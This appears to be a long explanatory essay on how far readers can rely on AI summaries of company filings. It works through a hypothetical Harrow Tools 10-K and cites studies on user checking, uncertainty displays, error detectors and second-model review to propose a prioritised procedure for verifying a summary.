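Some evidence suggests that AI summaries improve investors' judgements. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a December 2024 paper by Alex Kim, David Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Valeri Nikolaev and Eric So, who used transcripts of earnings calls from 200 companies. ChatGPT-4o wrote one summary of each call for people with little financial knowledge and another for people with college-level knowledge and investing experience. Each participant received either raw transcripts or one type of summary for two similar companies, with their names hidden, and predicted whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the following year.

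Summaries that matched the reader's level improved the accuracy of these forecasts by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for the others, compared with raw transcripts. Lee and colleagues used AI judges to measure whether a summary leads to the same verdict as the full text. Forecast accuracy is more informative because a summary that changes someone's view may change it for the better, and comparing the forecasts with later earnings can show this.

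There are two reasons for caution about the size of these gains. First, the transcripts date from 2010 to 2022, and ChatGPT-4o's training data probably included later news about many of the companies. If the model recognised a company despite the missing name, its summary could reflect some hindsight. Second, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew a related paper on AI summaries of company disclosures, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), in October 2025 after a co-author could not replicate key results. The withdrawal makes it more important to replicate the forecasting study independently before anyone relies on the 18%, though it doesn't refute that study, which is a separate paper with two more authors.

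The gap between 18% and 7% is plausible in any case, because sophisticated readers know what an add-back or a covenant is and can do more with the facts a summary includes. A summary may therefore widen the advantage they already have.

AI summaries can also help less experienced investors get information from the company itself, so they don't have to rely on the summary alone. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* reports a field experiment on companies' virtual conference calls. When investors had AI summaries, more of the questions came from less experienced people, and managers gave longer and more detailed answers.

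Whether a summary helps depends largely on what the reader would have done without it. At the accuracy rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the AI improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people with access would get about 67% of the puzzles right, which is much better than people without AI but well short of the 90% they could get by copying every answer. Most of that shortfall would come from under-reliance, because people opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles.

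Croom found a similar benefit with financial documents. Students who read the fixed page of AI answers did much better on the quiz than those without AI. But the quiz covered only the ten topics in the AI's answers, so it could not measure what else the students might have noticed if they had read the releases themselves.

Even a flawed summary is likely to help a private investor who would never have opened Harrow's 10-K, provided it doesn't make them confident enough to invest more than they otherwise would. A lender's analyst, though, would normally have read the loan agreement and seen how little room Harrow has left. If the analyst accepts "comfortably within the covenant" instead, the summary has replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

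## Whether readers check and what checking changes

Most users of AI tools say they check the output at least some of the time. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used them, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

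A quarter said they checked more when an error would have worse consequences. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or when it seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons to check the Harrow summary. The third is unlikely to prompt a check, because "leverage is comfortably within the covenant" seems logical.

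The 38% figure is probably too high for summaries, because Ryser and colleagues found that some people who said they always verified also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. The researchers also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

### What people do when someone watches

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers each use chatbots for half an hour on work they had already planned. The participants didn't know that the study was about checking. When they summarised a paper they knew, they checked points that clashed with what they remembered, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. Most people who ask for a summary of a 10-K haven't read it, so they are in the same position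 as the researchers summarising unfamiliar papers.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn may never happen. Six also noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected, in one case because the error made no difference to the task. Nine said they didn't trust these tools but used them anyway, so distrust doesn't guarantee that people will check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) treats checking as a routine that people can apply even to a tool they trust.

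People who check may still miss errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but those who opened more non-AI web pages were not more accurate. Some participants checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot. Research seldom distinguishes between trying to check and checking successfully. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) list 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers. All of them examine reliance, but only six examine checking.

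### What happens when the AI shows its uncertainty

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search Google before they decided.

A quarter of participants saw no information about uncertainty, and another quarter saw one score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and the last group saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain. The table gives the results, with separate figures for agreement when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

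| Display | Agreed with the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong | Final answer right | Said they relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |

None of the displays made people more accurate, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. With no display, people accepted about 52% of the wrong answers, even though a search box was on the screen.

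Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points when its answers were right and by about as much when they were wrong. These effects cancelled out because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the shading would have raised their accuracy from 79% to 84%, which is still below the 90% they would have reached by copying its answers.

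People checked less when they saw the step-by-step display. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without the display, and were also less likely to open links. The size of the drop in opening links is unclear because Villavicencio and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it. More of the people who saw the display said they had relied on the AI. The researchers suggest that people treated the display as a substitute for outside evidence.

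On a more favourable reading, people shown the step-by-step display may mainly have skipped searches they didn't need, which would explain why their accuracy held up. They searched on 33.9% of the questions where the AI was wrong, close to the overall search rate with no display, and on 15.7% of those where it was right. But a reader of the Harrow summary can't count on the same result, because displaying a model's uncertainty helps only if that uncertainty is higher where the model is wrong.

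The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as in their level of detail. The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities, and the others came from percentages the model stated. Villavicencio and colleagues also did not correct the scores for overconfidence, so readers might behave differently with a better-calibrated model.

### Using AI to judge news

Someone who doubts an AI summary may ask another chatbot to check it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how this kind of help affects people's own judgement over a month. They had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4.

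All participants used the same chatbot, and the study compared three stages of each session. Participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. It presented evidence and tried to persuade participants of the right answer when they were wrong, and reinforced their view when they were right. Finally, participants judged new items without the chatbot.

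With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The researchers had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so people who deferred to it nearly always benefited. But accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any AI help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this drop could be due to chance.

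Eighteen of the 67 participants began as sceptics but came to say the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes. The 15.3-point drop is an average for all 67, so it makes these participants' sense of progress doubtful but doesn't prove that they got worse.

The MIT News article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as relative to performance before the study started, but the baseline was the unaided test that followed the first AI session. The study also had no group that never used AI, so tiredness or boredom with the task may explain some of the decline.

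Danry, one of the two lead researchers, says an AI that asks questions is more likely to teach people to judge for themselves than one that gives direct answers. In the study, people whose conversations included guiding questions did somewhat better on later fakes (a correlation of 0.29), but this is only suggestive because the researchers didn't assign the questions at random. A cautious reader of the Harrow summary could still ask a chatbot which passages to read about the covenant, rather than whether the summary is right, and then judge the summary themselves.

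### What a passed check justifies

Suppose the reader looks up Harrow's net income and finds $62m in the right row, under the latest year, in a table in millions. They can now rely on that figure almost completely. They can also trust the other figures copied from that table a little more, because a model that had used the wrong column would probably have got net income wrong too.

The check is weaker evidence about the rest of the page. If two of the 20 statements are wrong and the reader checks five at random, there is a 55% chance that all five pass:

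(15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.55

With four wrong statements, the chance is still 28%. Readers also rarely choose statements to check at random. They tend to start with something easy to find, such as headline revenue, which the model was likely to get right.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that a harder statement, such as the one about leverage, is wrong. If it is right, headline revenue has a 99% chance of passing a check. If it is wrong, revenue is slightly less likely to pass, say 97%, because a misread table can affect both. After revenue passes, the chance that the leverage statement is wrong is

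(0.15 × 0.97) ÷ (0.15 × 0.97 + 0.85 × 0.99) = 14.7%

The check has barely changed the chance that the leverage statement is wrong. A failed check would be much more informative. If revenue were wrong, the same calculation would put that chance at 35%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the easy statement is likely to pass in either case.

A reader who checks a claim and finds it correct learns almost nothing about what the summary omits, such as the missing note about Harrow's leasing customer. Reading the whole debt note helps a little more than searching it for "$600m", because the reader may come across other facts.

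### How easy checks create too much confidence

A reader who has confirmed Harrow's revenue, net income and three other copied figures may remember only that "everything I checked was right". They may then apply that impression to the whole page, even though they checked only its easiest part.

Suppose 12 of a summary's 20 statements are copied figures, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other eight are calculations and judgements, each with a 15% chance. The summary then contains 1.32 errors on average. If a reader checks five of the copied figures, all five will pass about 95% of the time, and that result lowers the expected number of errors only to 1.27. Checking five of the harder statements instead, and correcting any mistakes, would lower it to 0.57.

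Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed a participant who had been given inaccurate quotations before and looked up one from an AI summary. The participant found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, accepted it, and didn't check the next two quotations. One success had apparently been enough, even though the model had joined two sentences into one quotation.

Other evidence suggests that people don't always generalise so freely. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) modelled how people change their beliefs about an AI after seeing one of its answers. A right answer to an easy question had little effect on how well they expected the AI to do on a hard one, while a wrong answer lowered their expectations. Readers who followed the calculation for Harrow would respond in much the same way. But people in that research could see that the questions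 differed in difficulty, whereas easy and hard statements look alike in a summary.

Telling readers where errors are likely seems to help. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people detect errors in all three areas tested. The review found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings about AI mistakes help.

### Checking without accounting knowledge

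A reader with no training in accounting can check a good deal of the Harrow summary, but not the parts that most need it.

| Check | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Net income is $62m | The right row, year and unit |
| Revenue grew 7.8% | Both years' figures and a calculator |
| The growth came from tool sales | To notice that revenue has two parts |
| Leverage is "comfortably" within the covenant | The lenders' definition of EBITDA and a sense of how much room is enough |
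| Nothing important is missing | Knowledge of what such filings usually disclose |

A reader can do the first two checks just by being careful. They could do the third with the income statement open, though they might not think to. For the last two, they have to find the relevant page and know what it means.

Such checks can fail. In the medical experiment, one participant reported careful web searches and great confidence in their answers, but got only half of them right. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to think critically is not enough when the subject is too difficult for them.

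An unskilled check should therefore change reliance less than a skilled one. Suppose a statement has a 15% chance of being wrong. If the reader's check would catch 95% of errors, passing it reduces that chance to just under 1%, but if the check would catch only half, passing reduces it only to 8%. A reader who can't tell whether "comfortably" is justified should treat the word as unchecked, however long they spent on it.

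### What checking costs

Checks vary in difficulty and in how long they take. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that readers can check some things in a scientific paper with a quick skim but must follow the argument closely to check others. The same is true of a 10-K. Even a simple text search can take several attempts. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched a participant search a paper for a three-word term from an AI summary and find nothing, then get a match after dropping the last word. Other searches failed because the model had reworded the source.

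*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when checking gets easier. Participants judged details that AI had extracted from three articles about conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Participants had either the full article, the three passages most relevant to the AI's answer, or an explanation written by a language model.

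People with the passages judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, and did so faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. This was a hard test for explanations, because the model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The result is still relevant to a reader who asks a chatbot why its summary says "comfortably", since that reader is also asking for a justification.

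*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reported similar results from an earlier experiment. Both retrieved passages and AI explanations made people better at judging claims, and the explanations were quicker to use than the passages. But when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than those with no help.

The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment came from short articles for the general public. The researchers found that the full text may be better for more complex answers, and they cite earlier work in which people who relied on excerpts missed important information. For Harrow, a passage with the cap would be enough to confirm 3.75, but the reader would need more of the loan agreement to find the definition of EBITDA.

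Making checks easier may not be enough if people don't use them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who influence one another. When the tool was poor and the tasks were hard, making checking easier did not reduce the harm from bad decisions, but letting users see others checking led nearly everyone to check. The study involved no real people, so this is only a hypothesis about workplaces.

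Instead of checking the summary, a reader can read the source. If a page takes two minutes, Harrow's 200 pages take 400 minutes, twice as long as checking all 20 statements at ten minutes each. But a reader who cares only about the company's debt might need 15 pages of the filing and loan agreement, which take 30 minutes, as long as checking three uncited statements. If the summary makes four or more uncited statements about debt, reading those pages is faster than checking the statements, and the reader also sees what the summary left out.

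## How to check a summary in limited time

Reviewing only the tables in a company's annual report takes about four hours, according to experts cited in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) by Kensho, the AI business of the financial-data company S&P Global. A reader with one hour will have to leave most of the Harrow summary unchecked, so choosing which statements to check matters more than checking quickly. Readers who work from the top down, or start with whatever is easiest to find, will spend most of the hour on statements that were probably right anyway.

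### Six steps in order

1. Name the decision, then mark the statements it rests on. A statement belongs on the list if the decision could change were it false.
2. Check the figures in those statements against the filing or its XBRL data, including the row label, the period and the unit.
3. Recompute every ratio and growth rate from its stated definition. If the summary doesn't give one, note which definition reproduces its number.
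4. Read the footnotes behind those figures, and any agreement the footnotes refer to.
5. List the material topics from the filing's own headings and mark the ones missing from the summary.
6. Sample the remaining statements with whatever time is left.

The first step is best done before opening the filing, because a reader who starts by browsing will end up checking the figures that are easy to confirm.

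For the second step, a reader can use the SEC's Company Facts service, which publishes companies' tagged figures but has gaps. Panda (2026) used it to build *FINVERBENCH*, a test of whether AI models can tell if financial statements add up. He started with 50 large companies and dropped seven because their filings used non-standard tags or lacked key items, and he notes that tagging errors remain common. Adjusted EBITDA is not a GAAP measure, so a reader will probably have to look for it in the text of the company's report.

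The fifth step depends on what is material, meaning important enough to affect a decision. Panda describes 5% as a common first rule of thumb, but the SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 warns against relying on any numerical threshold alone. For example, Harrow's $20m of restructuring costs look negligible at 1.6% of revenue, but they account for most of the $26m that EBITDA could apparently fall before the company breaches its covenant.

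A model can help with this step if the reader gives it the list of headings. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for errors in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest kind to detect. The models found 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, the models found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. These rates won't apply to summaries, because a missing topic is different from a missing step in an argument. But asking a model whether the summary covers each of the 30 headings is likely to work better than asking whether it left anything out.

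### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

chance of error × loss × chance the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose an investor is considering putting $20,000 into Harrow's shares. They think a statement in the summary has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they expect to lose $2,000 if they act on it and it is wrong. They believe a careful look at the filing would catch nine in ten errors.

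0.05 × $2,000 × 0.9 = $90

If the check takes 20 minutes and the investor values their time at $60 an hour, it costs $20 and is clearly worth making. With the same loss and cost, it would not be worthwhile if the chance of error were below about 1.1%. A prominent figure copied straight from the income statement has a chance of error close to that threshold, far below the 15% chance that a judgement might have.

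The loss from a wrong statement is the difference between the results of acting on it and acting on the right one, which is usually much less than the whole stake. If a statement can't affect the decision, the loss is zero, and even a high chance of error doesn't justify a check. For example, if the investor doesn't care which tools Harrow sells, there is no need to check what the summary says about them.

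Readers are most likely to overestimate the chance that a check catches the error. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and models could find errors inserted into financial documents, mostly Chinese and a few thousand words long. People found 61% of general errors (such as impossible dates), 45% of errors that required financial knowledge, and 44% of errors in reasoning (such as a growth rate that contradicted a later table).

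Searching a whole document for unknown errors is harder than looking up one figure, so 0.9 is reasonable for Harrow's net income. For "comfortably within the covenant", 0.5 may be more realistic. With a 15% chance of error, the check is still worth

0.15 × $2,000 × 0.5 = $150

The rule treats each statement separately, but a reader can often check several in one visit to the filing. In an hour with the debt note and the loan agreement, a reader can check every statement about Harrow's debt, and so should compare the combined value of those checks with the hour's $60 cost. The rule also doesn't account for false alarms, which waste time and can lead a reader to reject a correct statement.

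### Why random sampling comes last

Checking statements at random seems fair and needs no knowledge of accounting, but it is a slow way to find a few errors on one page. Suppose 2 of the 20 statements are faulty. As before, a sample of five has a 55% chance of missing both, which leaves a 45% chance of finding at least one. For a sample of ten, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (10 × 9) ÷ (20 × 19) = 76%

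| Statements checked | Finds at least one faulty statement | Finds both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 14 | 92% | 48% |

If a page contains two errors, a reader who checks half of it will miss both about one time in four. This estimate optimistically assumes that the reader recognises every faulty statement they check.

Random sampling also gives every statement the same priority. The leverage statement has the same 25% chance of being among the five as a sentence about where Harrow has its head office. A reader who already knows which statements the decision depends on has no reason to let a random draw determine whether those get checked.

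A small sample of statements is still worth checking at the end, because it can reveal errors where the reader had no reason to suspect them. The sample should be random or follow a fixed rule, such as every fourth statement. Errors cluster, so if the sample contains one, the other statements from the same table or year are worth checking next.

### The procedure on Harrow Tools

The investor has an hour. The times in the table are invented, and the last column tracks the statement that "leverage is comfortably within the covenant".

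| Step | Minutes | What the reader finds | Leverage statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | 5 | It rests on four statements: revenue growth, net income, net debt and leverage | On the list |
| 2. Check the figures | 10 | All of them match the filing | Passes |
| 3. Recompute | 5 | 7.8% and 3.2 are both correct, the second only with management's EBITDA | Passes, with a question |
| 4. Read the footnotes | 25 | The debt note refers to the loan agreement, which disallows the restructuring add-back | Caught |
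| 5. Compare headings | 10 | The summary has nothing on major customers | – |
| 6. Sample the rest | 5 | One or two more statements check out | – |

The fourth step reveals the problem with the leverage statement, because the ratio is 3.61 under the lenders' definition, close to the cap. A reader who wrote down "3.2 uses $186m" in the third step will notice when the loan agreement leads to $166m.

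An investor who stopped after the third step would have confirmed every number behind the statement and redone the division. They would probably trust "comfortably" more than before, and in that respect would be worse off. Checking the figures and the arithmetic is enough for many statements, but not for one that compares a figure with a limit somebody else has defined.

In the fourth step, the investor also reads the note on revenue, which shows that all the growth came from leasing. In the fifth step, the investor finds the large leasing customer that the summary omits, which no check of the summary's own statements would have revealed.

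With only 15 minutes, it would be better to take one statement through the first four steps than all four statements through the second step. The leverage statement is the obvious choice because it is the most likely to be wrong, and an error in it would probably cause the largest loss.

### Models that look for inconsistencies

Kensho built a test called FIND to measure how well models detect conflicting passages in a document. Financial experts edited real documents to introduce conflicts, such as a total that no longer matched its parts, and the models had to list every inconsistency they could find. The median document was about 60 pages long. The table shows the percentage of the inserted inconsistencies that two models found.

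| Type of document | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics reports | 87% | 92% |
| Quarterly company reports (10-Q) | 73% | 84% |
| S&P presale reports | 67% | 83% |
| Non-fiction books | 52% | 63% |
| Bond disclosures | 43% | 60% |
| Average | 64% | 76% |

Models did worse on longer documents and when the conflicting passages came late in the text. A 200-page 10-K is long by this standard, and its footnotes come near the end, so the 84% for quarterly reports is probably too high for Harrow.

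GPT-5 also reported many inconsistencies that the experts had not inserted. When experts reviewed a selection of these, they found that more than half were real conflicts in the original documents, and about two-thirds were real or close enough to be worth pointing out. A reader can expect roughly one in three such reports to be a false alarm, which is acceptable if checking each one takes a minute or two.

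FIND tests whether a document agrees with itself, not whether a summary agrees with its source. A reader could put the summary and the filing into one file and ask for conflicts between them, but Kensho did not test that. Kensho also describes self-consistency as a necessary condition, but a revenue figure can be the same on every page and still be wrong. For Harrow, a model given the loan agreement might detect two different EBITDA figures, but without the agreement there is no conflict to find.

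The older GPT-4o did worse in the tests by He and colleagues. It found between 52% and 79% of the errors, depending on the type, while people found 44% to 61%. But only 28% to 43% of its reports were correct, compared with 83% to 85% of people's. This suggests having the model list possible errors and a person check each one.

### Models that check whether the numbers add up

Panda's test takes the financial statements of 43 large US companies and changes a single figure by between 0.5% and 20%. Models then have to classify each set of statements as consistent or inconsistent. The main comparison used 62 sets with an error and 43 without.

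Nine of the fourteen models reported errors in at least 41 of the 43 sound sets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported errors in all 43. They also flagged every real error, but a checker that reports errors in every set gives the reader no information. A set of statements with a 10% chance of containing an error before such a check still has a 10% chance afterwards.

Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 came from real differences between a total and the rows shown. Panda had given the models simplified statements, with some rows left out, and a checklist of sums to try. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2bn, but reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0bn. The difference consisted of other current assets that the simplified statement left out. Panda warns that his checklist may have encouraged such false alarms, so the rates could be lower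 with another prompt. A reader who pastes part of a balance sheet into a chatbot and asks whether it adds up could easily get the same kind of false alarm.

Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than several of the models that failed, made no mistakes in this comparison. But some of the altered figures had decimals in statements otherwise given in whole millions, which made them easy to spot. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 still raised no false alarms but found only 79% of the errors.

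Panda also wrote an ordinary program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether net income is the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. It found 52.8% of the full collection of 1,942 errors and raised no false alarms. When he extended it to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. A spreadsheet is therefore better than most of these models at checking the few relationships that must hold exactly.

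None of these tools would catch the leverage statement. Harrow's accounts add up, and 600 ÷ 186 is 3.23.

### Detectors that work without the source

Pawar and colleagues tested thirteen error-detection methods, all of which estimate whether an answer is wrong without looking at any source document. On their financial summaries written by GPT-5.4, the methods scored between 0.41 and 0.75 on AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The lowest scores came from methods the researchers had trained on labelled examples. When the researchers raised the tolerated false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the methods found a substantially larger share of the errors on some other datasets but hardly any more on the financial summaries.

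These methods are meant for cases where no trusted document is available. Someone with a summary of a 10-K also has the 10-K, and checking a figure against the filing will nearly always be more informative than a score from one of these methods.

### Displays that make checking easier

A display can direct a reader's attention without giving a verdict. When Xu and colleagues coloured quotations by how well they matched the source, participants hovered over each doubtful quotation 3.2 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for each well-matched one. The colours also raised the tool's trust rating from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. That increase is reasonable only if readers remember that a quotation can match the source and still support a misleading statement.

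A separate team at Virginia Tech tested whether the arrangement of the source documents matters (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*). In the study, 18 people checked summaries of 60 news articles. One layout listed the articles in order. The other two spread them over a canvas, either next to the related part of the summary or close to similar articles. All three layouts showed the same links to evidence and the same automatic judgements of each claim, so only the arrangement differed.

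Participants averaged 8.61 over ten tasks with either canvas and 6.33 with the list. The canvas arranged around the summary was also faster, at 8.24 minutes against 12.25. Nearly all of the gain in score came from tasks about coverage. The share of people who correctly identified the topics in the articles rose by more than 70 percentage points. The layouts made little difference on tasks about whether the sources supported a claim. On one of these tasks, people felt more confident with the summary-based canvas but were no more accurate.

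The study had only 18 participants and used 60 short articles on two unrelated subjects, which are very different from one long filing. But the result supports checking coverage as a separate step, and a reader can approximate the layout on paper by printing the filing's table of contents and writing the number of each summary statement next to every heading it draws on. The headings with no numbers beside them are the list for step five.

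### When a second model is an independent check

Many readers will ask a second chatbot to check the summary. This helps only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes. Suppose each model gets a statement wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a statement they agree on has at most about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, even if every mistake leads to the same wrong answer. If the second model repeats the first one's mistakes 60% of the time, that chance is about 3%, so their agreement removes less than half of the risk.

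*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture. This is a problem for readers who compare two models, because they will naturally choose two of the best.

The best evidence on whether a second model helps find errors is Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material, each in a new conversation, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by a different company's model together found 56.7%. The findings also overlapped less when the two reviews came from different models.

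The improvement may have come from the stronger outside model, GPT-5.4, being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original model. Song is the sole researcher, and the study includes no company filings. The study still suggests choosing a strong model from another developer, but with modest expectations, since the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

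Asking the same model to check again in the same conversation appears to make the results worse. In an earlier study that Song summarises, a second round raised false positives by 62% without finding more errors. Starting a new conversation is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. When Song reanalysed reviews from that earlier work, leaving out one run of doubtful origin, new conversations had improved the results only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance.

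For the Harrow summary, the text given to the second model matters at least as much as who made the model. If both models get only the main report, both will probably calculate leverage as 3.2, and their agreement will look like confirmation. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) describes a related flaw in a test of models on real financing documents. People who had read the whole document wrote the correct answers, but the models saw only an extract that might not contain the evidence. In the same paper, 12 model configurations answered each question 20 times. When the answers to a question differ, at least one is wrong, but the answers alone don't show which. Disagreement between two chatbots similarly doesn't show which one is wrong, so it is a good reason to open the filing rather than take a third model's vote.

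A second model may also approve an error because it is lenient. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates a model's leniency towards all wrong answers from its preference for its own. Switching to another model removes the preference, but the new model may be just as lenient. A reader can test for this by changing one figure before asking for the check, for example by giving Harrow's net income as $71m. If the second model marks the altered figure as correct, its approval of the other 19 statements is weak evidence that they are accurate. If it flags both the altered figure and the correct revenue figure, its objections are not a reliable sign of errors.

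The second model's check is most independent when it starts from the source and the model isn't given the first model's conclusion. For the covenant, the reader would upload the filing and the loan agreement to a new conversation and ask, "How does the agreement define EBITDA for the leverage covenant, and what is Harrow's ratio on that definition?" Asking "Is leverage comfortably within the covenant?" could lead the second model to agree, because the question suggests the answer. If the model answers 3.61 and quotes the clause, the reader can find the passage in the agreement that settles the matter.
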